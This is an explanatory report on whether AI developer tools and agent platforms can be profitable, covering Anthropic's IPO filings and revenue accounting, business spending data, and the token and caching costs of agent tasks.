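# Can AI developer tools and agent platforms pay their way?

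## Who pays whom when a developer uses an AI tool?

AI developer tools use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to help people build software. The simplest tools suggest the next line of code while a programmer types. The most capable take an instruction ("find out why the login page crashes"), work on it for minutes or hours and return a finished change.

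Every request to an AI tool uses expensive processors in a data centre, so a heavy user costs more to serve than a light one. With ordinary software, the two cost about the same, and an extra user costs the maker almost nothing. A company can therefore sell a great deal of AI and still lose money, and you can't tell from its sales figures alone whether it is profitable. The company that charges the customer often owns neither the model nor the machines, so it has to pay part of that money to the companies that do.

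### One payment, four companies

A hypothetical company sells a coding tool and rents the models inside it from another company. Its $100 of sales comes from a software company that paid for its programmers' accounts.

When a programmer types a request, the tool gathers the relevant files, adds its own instructions and sends everything to a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program make requests of another. The model developer, the company that trained the model, meters this use and charges by the token, a unit of text equal to roughly three quarters of an English word. Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference. Training the model is a separate and very large expense.

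In Lauricella's interview *How Anthropic makes money*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, gives the list price of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 as $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those prices, a request with 2,000 tokens of code and a 400-token reply costs the tool maker two cents.

Two cents is easy to absorb, but agents multiply the charges. An agent is a model run in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a file search or a test run, takes in the result, and continues until the task is done. The software around the model, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and loop, is called the harness. Each turn of the loop is another paid request, usually including the text of earlier turns, so a single sentence from the programmer can set off dozens of charges. The tool maker writes the harness, so it has some control over how many tokens a task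 uses, but the model developer sets the price of each token.

Suppose $55 of the $100 goes to the model developer this way. The model developer mostly rents the computers it needs. Anthropic is the best-documented case because it has applied to sell shares to the public, and US law required it to disclose its finances first, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 26, 2026). Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI supply it with computing.

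The software company pays by the month and the tool maker by the token, but the model developer commits to pay for computing capacity years ahead. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) lists minimum spending that Anthropic owes "regardless of actual usage": at least $44.9 billion to Microsoft through May 2033, about $114.5 billion to Google through July 2033 and $110.0 billion to Amazon through April 2036. A week later Anthropic raised the Google figure to about $121.3 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic's customers have promised much less. Many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). A fall in demand would therefore reduce the model developer's income but not most of its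 computing bill.

### Where the chain bends

Few real payments follow such a simple chain. When Anthropic sells its coding agent, Claude Code, to a programmer, there is no separate tool maker. The chain is longer with Vercel, a company that helps developers make websites, because Vercel uses Claude internally and also makes it available to developers on its platform.

Cloud companies supply computing power to AI companies and also resell their models. Amazon's cloud division sells Claude to its business customers through a service called Bedrock, and Google and Microsoft also resell Anthropic's models. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60% of it, according to 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese account of what Reuters found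 in a confidential draft of Anthropic's IPO filing.

Zinner reports that Google also bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, and Amazon about $5.0 billion under one signed in April. Amazon, which also rents computing to Anthropic and sells its models, holds $6.2 billion of older interest-free loans to the company. When these fall due, Amazon may choose to recover the money by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements.

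Only the customer's $100 is evidence of whether programmers want the product, not the money that a supplier invests in a model developer and the developer then spends on the supplier's computers. Adding up the revenues of the companies in the chain overstates the size of the market, because the $55 in the example counts as revenue for both the tool maker and the model developer.

### What is for sale

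A developer can pay for four things. A seat is an account for one person at a fixed monthly fee. Metered API access is direct use of the model, billed by the token, for customers to build into their own products. An agent platform is a service on which customers build, run or buy agents. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, lists Claude Managed Agents among Anthropic's agent platforms. Hosting is a place to run the finished software, and companies such as Vercel now sell model access alongside it.

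Metered use brought Anthropic about $3.8 billion in 2025, compared with $789 million from subscriptions, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. Not every seller has that mix, and many are moving away from fixed fees.

### The accounts of a firm with $100 of sales

Revenue is what a company earned in a period from things it delivered in that period. The invented firm's revenue is $100.

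Cost of revenue is what the tool company spends directly on delivering its product. Here that is $55 for tokens plus, say, $5 for servers and customer support, or $60 in all. Subtracting this from $100 of revenue leaves $40 of gross profit. Gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue, here 40%.

The firm also has to improve the product, find customers and keep an office. If development costs $25, sales and marketing $20 and administration $5, the total is $50 and the firm has an operating loss of $10. If the total were $30, it would have an operating profit of $10.

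Net profit is operating profit after interest, taxes and changes in the value of financial instruments. For young AI companies, it can be close to useless as a measure. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of the difference was a non-cash change in the value of notes and similar instruments that investors held.

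Gross margin includes only part of a model developer's computing costs. Inference for paying customers is a cost of revenue, so it reduces gross margin, but computing for research on the next model is a development cost and is left out. A developer can therefore have a good gross margin and still lose money once development costs are counted. Kahn put Anthropic's cost of revenue for the tokens it served at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, while Zinner put all its computing and infrastructure at 55% of revenue, or about $9 billion.

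### A run rate is not a year's revenue

AI companies often announce a run rate, also known as annualised revenue. *Show Your Work* describes the usual calculation as the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If the invented firm took its $100 in December, its run rate is $1,200, even if it opened on December 1.

The gap between run rate and revenue is large for a company that grows quickly. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) puts Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 at $9 billion. Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was $4.585 billion. Both numbers are right. In July 2026 the run rate passed $65 billion, or about $5.4 billion a month, but the quarterly figures in the company's filings add up to about $35 billion for the twelve months to the end of September.

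When sales are rising, the run rate can be a better guide to next year's revenue than last year's total. But it assumes that every coming month will match the latest one, and customers who pay by the token haven't committed to that. Rolfes calls Anthropic's revenue repeatable "but not necessarily contractual". Private companies also disclose little about how they calculate the run rate, a complaint that Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* raises about both OpenAI and Anthropic.

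A run rate also leaves out costs. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third, and any run rate would have risen with it. But its operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributed the change mainly to $5.0 billion of computing under expensive short-term contracts and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

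### Whose dollar is it?

Suppose now that the invented firm makes its $100 of sales through a cloud company's marketplace, which keeps $16. Also suppose that this fee makes up most of the $20 the firm spends on sales and marketing. The firm can book $100 of revenue and a $16 selling cost, or it can book the sales net, as $84 of revenue.

| | Booked in full | Booked net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $84 |
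| Cost of revenue | $60 | $60 |
| Gross profit | $40 | $24 |
| Gross margin | 40% | 29% |
| Development, sales, administration | $50 | $34 |
| Operating result | –$10 | –$10 |

The same money changes hands under either accounting method, but the firm that books the full amount as revenue looks bigger, and its gross margin looks much healthier.

US accounting rules require a seller to book the full price if it is the "principal" in the sale and only its share if it is an "agent" (an accounting term unrelated to AI agents). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) quotes the accounting professor Francine McKenna, who says the test is who controls the relationship with the client and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. Two companies with the same business can apply the rules in good faith and reach different answers.

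Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI, count revenue from sales through cloud partners differently. According to a now-popular account that Patience wrote in June 2026, before Anthropic's accounts were public, when a customer buys $1 of tokens through a cloud partner, Anthropic counts the whole dollar and OpenAI counts about 20 cents.

Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, confirmed from the public filing that Anthropic counts the full value of its cloud-marketplace sales as revenue. According to the draft that Reuters saw, about $2.16 billion of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, or 47%, came through Amazon and Google. Reuters calculated that the two kept about $351 million of it, roughly 16 cents on the dollar. Anthropic records that amount under sales, marketing and partner costs.

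The evidence for the OpenAI half is weaker. Axios, citing The Information, says that OpenAI records only its share of certain partner sales, but gives no percentage. The 20-cent figure comes only from Patience, and it applies only to sales through partners such as Microsoft, not to what customers pay OpenAI directly.

Even if the 20 cents is exactly right, it isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's dollar, because Anthropic has to pay for inference out of that dollar. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the provider in those sales, and a provider would normally bear the cost of running the service, so OpenAI's 20 cents may be nearly all margin.

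Taking out the $351 million would lower Anthropic's 2025 revenue by just under 8%. The cloud share was about the same in the first half of 2026, at 48% according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). If the fee also stayed the same, net booking would take about $5 billion off the $65 billion run rate, which is within the 6% to 10% range that a source familiar with Anthropic's finances gave Axios. OpenAI has told investors and staff that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars. The amount is about right, but OpenAI's own run rate was then about $25 billion lower than Anthropic's, and the accounting explains perhaps a fifth of that gap.

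### Three tests

A business that sells AI to developers has to pass three tests before one can call it viable.

The price must cover the cost of serving the customer. The invented firm's price exceeds that cost by $40, though a few heavy users can cost more than they pay even when the average customer does not.

What is left must then cover development and sales, and here the firm falls $10 short. A young company can reasonably run such a shortfall for a while if its sales are growing faster than its other costs. A model developer can keep using this excuse for longer than it should, because it has to keep training new models or it will soon lose its customers to a better one.

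Finally, the firm must be able to keep its revenue despite competition, which no line in the accounts measures. If a rival forces the firm to charge $80 for the same work, its gross profit halves to $20 and its operating loss triples to $30. Below $60, it loses money on every sale. Cheaper tokens would reduce the loss, but the tool maker's saving would be the model developer's lost revenue, and the model developer would still have to pay the data centre.

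## Who buys AI developer tools, and how much do they spend?

Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September 30, 2026. About 1,900 of them pay $1 million or more a year, and about 250 pay $10 million or more. Anthropic disclosed these counts in its prospectus and later amendments.

Anthropic's customer list has grown very fast. Only about 950 customers had passed the $100,000 mark a year earlier, according to Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, Part 2*, a newsletter on the filing. Bajarin and Weinbach (2026), in *Anthropic and the Intelligence Utility Thesis*, counted just over 500 customers above $1 million in March. That number had passed 1,000 by June, according to PitchBook (2026), and nearly doubled again by the autumn.

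Half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, now pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. Fried (2026) also reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that these companies spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. Optimists see this as room to grow, but it also means that few of these companies depend on Claude for much of what they do.

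Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, gives a price range of $70 to $78 for 825 million shares, which makes the offering worth $58 billion to $64 billion. Anthropic has an obvious interest in presenting itself favorably, and the US securities regulator does not vouch for the accuracy of a prospectus. But investors can sue over material misstatements in one, so the counts deserve more trust than a number in a press release.

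The counts also cover everyone who buys Claude, including people who don't write software. Deloitte, for example, has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, most of whom are presumably not programmers.

### How much the large customers pay

The three bands imply a minimum. Each customer must pay at least the amount at the bottom of its band:

| Yearly spending | Customers | Least they can have paid together |
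|---|---|---|
| $10 million or more | 250 | $2.5 billion |
| $1 million to $10 million | 1,650 | $1.65 billion |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 10,000 | $1.0 billion |
| All three bands | 11,900 | $5.15 billion |

Sacra puts the actual figure at $26.1 billion, about five times the minimum and 74% of Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months. The minimum is so low because it counts a customer that pays $900,000 as if it paid $100,000, and because the top band has no upper limit.

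Most importantly, the figure for the 11,900 customers gives a minimum spend but no maximum. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of its $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Those five paid about $8.3 billion, which is more than the minimum for all 11,900 customers over a full year. That is an average of about $185 million a month each.

Some customers may have briefly spent far more than that. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) relayed a report that one client had spent $500 million on Claude in a single month. The report could be true, but the client can't have kept spending at that rate. Nine such months would come to $4.5 billion, or 13.5% of Anthropic's revenue, and no customer accounted for more than 10%.

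About 40 million smaller customers brought in the remaining 26%, or about $9.2 billion. They spent an average of roughly $230 each over the year, or $19 a month. Claude Pro, the cheapest paid plan for individuals, costs $20 a month, although many of these customers will have joined partway through the year.

Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms. According to Fried, some outside experts think much of that revenue came from distillation, in which a rival queries a model an enormous number of times and trains its own model on the answers. Such buyers spend heavily, but the revenue ends when Anthropic closes their accounts.

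### What 900% retention means

Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900%. This measure is the amount a company's customers from a year ago pay now, divided by what they paid then. Customers who have left count as zero, and new customers are excluded.

Suppose ten customers paid a company a total of $100 last year. Two have since left, and the other eight now pay a total of $900 a year. Net revenue retention is 900%, even though the company lost a fifth of its customers.

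Net revenue retention of 100% means that a company's existing customers, as a group, spend as much as they did before. PitchBook, which thought highly of Anthropic's business, guessed in June that the company's figure was at least 140% and perhaps 170%. The reported figure is more than five times 170%.

Retention of 900% is possible because customers pay by the token. A company that buys seats spends more only if it adds people or moves to a more expensive plan, but a company that pays by the token can start with a small trial and later use the tool for half its programming work. The measure also weights customers by how much they spend, so a few very large accounts can raise it a lot while the typical customer's spending grows much less.

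Most of Anthropic's growth therefore seems to have come from customers it already had. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of the same period in 2025. If existing customers spent nine times as much as a year earlier, they account for about 70% of the new total, and customers who joined within the year for about 30%. This is a rough estimate, since the retention figure may cover a slightly different period or group.

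These customers' spending is unlikely to grow by 900% for a second year. That would take it from about $35 billion to more than $300 billion. The analyst Ben Bajarin, whom Fried quotes, puts all spending on enterprise software outside China at almost $1.5 trillion a year, so one AI company would be receiving the equivalent of a fifth of that total. Growth has already slowed. In *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) reports from the latest accounts that revenue grew by 47% from the second quarter to the third, after growing by 144% the quarter before.

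### The biggest customers may be tool makers

Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, or about $550 million apiece, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's leaked draft prospectus. Some investors believe they are Cursor, an AI code editor, and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant.

Neither company has confirmed this, but the guess is reasonable. GitHub began offering Claude in Copilot in 2024, and Cursor has said that its more expensive plans depend on multi-year partnerships with model developers, including Anthropic.

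If the investors are right, almost a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue was money that programmers and their employers had first paid to two other companies for their tools. Both tools also offer models from Anthropic's rivals, so these two customers could leave Anthropic more easily than most.

Anthropic has become less dependent on its largest accounts since then. Its top five customers provided 21% of revenue in the third quarter. They provided about 25% over the first nine months, so their share in the first half must have been closer to 29%, assuming the same five companies led throughout.

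### Revenue by product

Revenue for individual coding products is much harder to find. Galileo Research (2026), an anonymous investment memo from May, puts Claude Code's run rate at more than $2.5 billion. The memo is a weak source, and the figure looks old because it would make Claude Code only 6% of Anthropic's total run rate, which the same memo estimated at around $44 billion by then.

That is hard to reconcile with what people in the industry think Anthropic sells. The programmer Simon Willison argues in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex finally persuaded customers to pay a lot of money. OpenAI said in February that ChatGPT, by contrast, had more than 900 million weekly users but only 50 million paying consumer subscribers, or about 5.6%.

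So the Claude Code figure is probably months out of date, and it is also unclear which revenue should count as Claude Code's. A programmer can pay for Claude Code through a $20 subscription that also covers ordinary chat, and an accountant has to decide how much of the $20 to assign to each. A programmer who uses Claude through Cursor or Copilot adds to Anthropic's revenue but not to Claude Code's. In September 2026 Anthropic began to merge Cowork, its agent for office work, into its chat application, which will make such divisions even more arbitrary.

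Codex and Copilot pose the same problem, but less information is available about them. OpenAI has not yet filed public accounts, so outsiders cannot check a run rate for Codex against recognised revenue. For Copilot, the most important figure is how much of its revenue Microsoft passes on to model developers, which cannot be worked out from a subscriber count.

The figures for Anthropic's sales by payment method are more reliable. Metered use, for which customers' bills rise and fall with how much they use, brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of revenue, in the first nine months of 2026. Subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion.

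Anthropic's run rate uses the same division. According to a person familiar with the matter, cited by Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews and relayed by Willison (2026), Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of metered sales by 13, then adds monthly subscription income multiplied by 12. Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, so a long month can't inflate the result. Multiplying a 31-day month by 12 would count 372 days.

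The run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, then passed $30 billion by early April and $47 billion in May, according to company announcements that Willison collected. Sacra estimates that it was $80 billion at the end of October.

### What card payments show

Anthropic's accounts cover only one seller. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software to US businesses, can see what its customers pay to many sellers, and it publishes the results each month as the Ramp AI Index.

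The index covers more than 85,000 businesses. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) counts a business as an adopter in a given month if it made any payment for an AI product or service. By that definition, 55.9% of the businesses were adopters in September 2026, up from 50.6% in April.

Payments are better evidence than opinions, but the sample consists of Ramp's customers, who are not a random selection of American companies. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, drops this qualification and puts the share at more than half of "all businesses". It uses Ramp's data, so it is not independent confirmation. Ramp gains publicity from the index, and it may benefit from worry about AI bills because it sells software that helps companies control their spending.

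Ramp also tracks which sellers the businesses pay. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April, when 34.4% of businesses paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI. By August the shares were 43.8% and 39.8%, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Many businesses evidently pay both. Each paying business counts equally in these percentages, whether it is a design studio with one $20 account or a bank with a $20 million contract.

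AI spending per employee varies widely among companies. In July, the median firm among the top 1% of spenders paid $7,400 per employee for the month, while the top 10% paid roughly $650, according to PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026). The $7,400 figure was more than 600 times what a typical company paid, which implies that the typical company paid about $12 per employee.

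A firm that spends $7,400 a month per employee on AI spends nearly $89,000 a year on each one, about as much as a salary. Staff at many ordinary companies are unlikely to use that much. Some of these firms are probably small companies that build products on top of models, whose bills would include tokens they resell to customers. The typical firm may be in a different business from the top 1%, so investors may be wrong to expect its spending to reach the same level.

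Ramp later revised the July figure up to $7,976 as more transactions came in, then reported a 9.7% fall to $7,205 in August. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, suggested that summer holidays and cheaper tokens each explained part of the fall. The group is small, so its figures fluctuate. Total AI spending had reached a new peak by October, but it grew by only 1.65% that month, according to Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

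Ramp's data also suggest that most business use of AI tools begins with a person at work. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that businesses' token use is steady through the working week and drops sharply at the weekend, just as their card spending does, and that the weekend share is not rising. Agents that worked around the clock without direction would use tokens at weekends too. The evidence is not conclusive, because an agent that answers customer emails would also be less busy on a Sunday if customers write less often then. But it suggests that spending still depends on how many people use these tools and how much work they hand over.

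### What surveys show

Surveys can cover things that payment data doesn't show, such as what a company uses AI for, but respondents may not know the answers or may not be typical.

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026, and nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. This is far above Ramp's 55.9%, but both figures can be right. Benaich points out that 36% of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, whereas Ramp's index counts every business in its sample equally. McKinsey's figure also includes employees' use of free chatbots, which Ramp's does not. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, and the people who answer its survey may be more interested in AI than most.

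The most widely cited survey on coding is by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, which questioned 495 US decision-makers in November 2025. Bajarin and Weinbach cite its estimate that Claude had 54% of the coding market and OpenAI 21%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it benefits if people believe the estimate. The survey is also a year old and predates most of the growth described above.

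Menlo estimated that Anthropic's share of the coding market was more than two and a half times OpenAI's, while Ramp's August figures put the two companies almost level. The figures differ mostly because Ramp counts the businesses that pay each company anything for any purpose. Anthropic could easily have a large lead among programmers and a narrow one across all businesses. Neither source is enough to establish how large its lead in coding is today.

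### What one user costs

Usage logs give the closest view of what individual programmers spend. Requesty runs a gateway, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many developers and puts the charges on one bill. In a 2026 paper on its own logs, the company reported that active users spent a mean of $92 a month, with a long tail of heavy users.

When a few users spend far more than the rest, the mean is a poor guide to what a typical user spends. If nine people spend $12 a month and a tenth person spends $812, the mean is $92, which is far from what any of them spends. A company that budgets $92 a head for a small team could spend far more or far less than planned, depending on whether the team includes a heavy user.

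Gateway customers are also an unusual group, since only 6.4% of the businesses in Ramp's data that pay for AI use this kind of routing platform. Gateway logs also don't include usage through subscriptions that programmers buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

Employers pay an average of under $75 a month for each Claude Enterprise user who does not write code, according to Anthropic's prospectus, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. The table compares the monthly amounts.

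| Who pays | Monthly amount | What the amount covers |
|---|---|---|
| Typical firm, July (PYMNTS) | about $12 per employee | All AI, averaged over staff who may not use it |
| Anthropic's smaller customers, year to September (from Sacra's figures) | about $19 per customer | Claude only |
| Claude Enterprise users who do not code (Rijo) | under $75 per user | Claude only |
| Requesty's active users | $92 per user, mean | Model use through one gateway |
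| Top 10% of firms, July (PYMNTS) | about $650 per employee | All AI |
| Top 1% of firms, August (Ramp) | $7,205 per employee | All AI, perhaps including tokens for resale |

### A few buyers provide most of the money

Spending is very concentrated. Anthropic's 11,900 large customers are about 0.03% of all its customers but bring in 74% of its revenue. Spending is also concentrated among these large customers. If the five biggest paid at least $8.3 billion of the group's $26.1 billion, the others averaged at most $1.5 million each. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) describes a similar pattern among its own business customers, with the heaviest users and organisations pulling ahead of the rest.

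A survey of how many companies use AI is therefore a poor guide to revenue. If every business in Ramp's sample that pays nothing for AI bought one $20 subscription, adoption would jump to 100% but total spending would hardly change. If five companies switched to a cheaper model, Anthropic could lose billions of dollars, while the adoption rate would barely change.

The sources differ most on how fast spending is growing now. Sacra's estimates imply that Anthropic's run rate grew by about 7% a month between July and October, while the businesses in Ramp's data raised their AI spending by 1.65% in October. Anthropic may be taking customers from rivals, and it also sells outside the United States, which Ramp's index does not cover. Ramp may also miss some of the largest purchases, because companies that buy Claude through a cloud marketplace pay for it on their cloud bill, where it may be hard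 to distinguish from ordinary spending on servers.

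## What does one agent task cost to run?

Fixing a single bug with an agent can cost several dollars. Each step is a separate paid request that includes the text of the earlier steps, so a long task costs far more than a short one. This is probably a major reason a few buyers spend so much more than the rest.

### The whole history at every step

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the harness has to resend everything from the earlier steps each time. The input therefore gets longer at every step, even when every step does the same amount of work.

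Suppose a task starts with a prompt of b tokens, which contains the harness's instructions, descriptions of the tools and the programmer's request. Each step then adds a tokens, made up of what the model wrote and the file or test result that came back. The model reads b tokens at step 1, b + a at step 2, b + 2a at step 3 and b + (T − 1)a at step T. Over the whole task that comes to:

total input = T·b + a·T(T − 1)/2

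An agent that starts with a 20,000-token prompt and adds 2,000 tokens per step processes 3.45 million input tokens over 50 steps. The model reads the starting prompt 50 times, for 1 million tokens, and the growing history adds 2,000 × 1,225 (the sum of 1 through 49), or 2.45 million. Only 118,000 of these tokens are new (20,000 at the start and 2,000 for each of the 49 later steps), so the model reads each new token about 29 times on average.

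With 100 steps the total is 11.9 million, so doubling the steps requires almost three and a half times as much reading. This growth is quadratic, because the history part of the formula rises with the square of the number of steps, although *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls it exponential. Quadratic growth is still fast enough to put a task over budget.

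### What prompt caching saves

Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching. When a model processes text, it computes intermediate results for every token. The provider can keep those results and load them when a later request begins with the same text, which is much cheaper than computing them again. Customers pay a little extra to store text (a cache write) and very little to reuse it (a cache read).

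Claude Fable 5.2, the most capable model Anthropic sells to the general public, costs $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million cache reads, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Cache writes cost $10 per million tokens to keep the text available for five minutes and $16 for an hour, Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

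At these prices, input for the 50-step task costs $27.60 without caching. With caching, storing the 118,000 new tokens costs $1.18, and reading back the other 3.33 million costs 67 cents. If the model wrote 400 of the 2,000 tokens in each step, its output adds 80 cents with or without caching.

| Fable 5.2 at list prices | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens read | 3.45 million | 11.9 million |
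| New input tokens | 118,000 | 218,000 |
| Output tokens | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Bill without caching | $28.40 | $96.80 |
| Bill with caching | $2.65 | $6.12 |

Caching cuts the cost of the shorter task by more than 90%, and doubling the steps now multiplies the cost by 2.3 instead of 3.4. But the total cost of rereading still grows quadratically with the number of steps. Each step costs about 3.6 cents for new text and output, however long the task has run. Rereading adds a fraction of a cent per step at first, and more than 3.6 cents per step after about step 80. If a 100-step job can be split into two unrelated 50-step jobs, the total cost falls from $6.12 to $5.29.

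Small differences in the cache price can noticeably change the cost of a task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the same headline prices as Fable 5.2, $8 and $40, but its cache reads cost $0.40 per million tokens, according to TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra*. If both models used the same number of tokens, the 50-step task would cost $3.31 on Astra, 25% more than on Fable 5.2. OpenAI also doubles the input and cache prices for any request with more than 272,000 input tokens, a size the agent in this example would reach after about 127 steps.

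### How caching fails

Caching works only if the new request matches the stored text exactly from the first token onward. A change near the top makes everything below it count as new.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Silent and Costly*, found 120 mistakes of this kind that developers had fixed in ten popular open-source agent programs. In 108 of these cases, the program produced no error and the agent kept giving correct answers, but it cost more to run. PrivateGPT put the current time, down to a fraction of a second, at the top of its instructions, so no two requests began with the same text. Its developers fixed this by giving only the date. In Hermes-Agent, a component rebuilt the instructions at every turn, which raised costs by roughly 75%.

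Zhang and colleagues could count only the mistakes that somebody noticed, so they presumably missed many silent ones. In the worst case, a harness that pays to store the history at every step and never reuses it would spend $34.50 on input in the 50-step example, more than it would spend without caching.

Even with a correct harness, a task costs more when the programmer takes long breaks. If the five-minute cache expires during a break before step 50, the provider charges $1.18 to store the history again, when reading it back would have cost about two cents. Using the one-hour cache throughout adds 71 cents to the task, which is worthwhile for anyone likely to take a break late in a long session. According to Zhang and colleagues, when Anthropic cut its default cache duration from an hour to five minutes, programs whose code had not changed began to miss the cache much more often.

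Caching saves money when the software does it correctly. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) tested four flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on long agent tasks and found that caching significantly cut costs on all four. Caching only the fixed instructions at the start of the prompt gave the most consistent improvement in cost and speed.

### What agents use in practice

The invented task is close to a real one. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, also runs FrontierCode, a test of whether a project's maintainers would accept an AI's change to their code. Cognition's *Fable 5.1 in Devin and Why It's Cheaper than Opus 5* (2026) reports that a typical FrontierCode task on Claude Fable 5.1 used about 3 million cached tokens, 70,000 uncached input tokens and 21,000 output tokens. That cost $2.68 at the time and would cost about $2.14 at Fable 5.2's prices.

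Before September 2026, cache reads made up most of such a bill. The developer paddo (2026), in *Two Meters*, priced ten days of personal Claude Code sessions at list rates and found that cache reads accounted for 67% of the cost over 8,002 turns on Fable 5. Then Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and cut its cache-read price from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens. In Cognition's figures, the share of cache reads in the cost of a task fell from 62% to 29%, and output became the largest item. (The cut applied only to use that Anthropic bills by the token, so it did little for people on fixed monthly plans.)

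The other costs are small. Anthropic charges $0.08 an hour to run an agent on its own platform and $10 per 1,000 web searches, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*.

Costs vary widely around the average, though. Bai and colleagues ran eight models, most of them released in 2025, on 500 real bug reports from a test called SWE-bench Verified, with four attempts at each. An agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code. On average, the most expensive of the four attempts at a problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases it used 30 times as many tokens.

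Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, agents repeatedly reopened and re-edited the same files, and for the costlier models about half of all file actions were such repeats. Models also used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, used roughly 2 million more tokens on the unsolved problems, while OpenAI's GPT-5 used less than half a million more.

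Failed attempts cost money too, so each success costs more than a single attempt. If a $2.65 attempt works half the time, each success costs $5.30 on average, before the cost of checking whether the attempts worked. Checking usually isn't cheap, because a programmer has to read the code.

The cost of a task is also hard to predict. Experienced programmers' estimates of how long a person would need for each SWE-bench problem were only loosely related to the number of tokens that agents used. Bai and colleagues also asked the models to forecast their own token use before they started. The best correlation with actual use was 0.39, where 1 would be perfect, and every model guessed too low. A company that quotes a fixed price for a finished task therefore risks losing money on each one, although the errors should partly cancel out over thousands of tasks.

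Newer tests and higher settings cost far more. Anthropic lets customers choose an effort level, which governs how much a model reasons and checks before it finishes. Franzen gives the costs that Anthropic measured on the harder second version of FrontierCode:

| Model and effort level | Test | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, medium | FrontierCode 1.1 | $5.84 |
| Opus 5, medium | FrontierCode 1.1 | $3.51 |
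| Fable 5.1, medium | FrontierCode 1.1 | $2.68 |
| Fable 5.2, high | FrontierCode 2.0 | $6.72 |
| Opus 5.5, max | FrontierCode 2.0 | $12.82 |
| Fable 5.2, max | FrontierCode 2.0 | $44.70 |

Fable 5.2 cost more at its highest setting than one level down, but scored worse. Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern in much older models. The table also shows why the price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task. Opus 5.5 costs half as much as Fable 5.2 per token of ordinary input and output, but it cost almost twice as much per task to reach nearly the same score.

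### What a token costs the provider

List prices show what the customer pays. The provider's own cost per token is the hourly cost of its hardware divided by the number of tokens the hardware serves in that hour. If a server costs $16 an hour and produces 50 million tokens in that time, each million tokens costs the provider 32 cents. If customers send only enough work for 25 million tokens, each million costs 64 cents.

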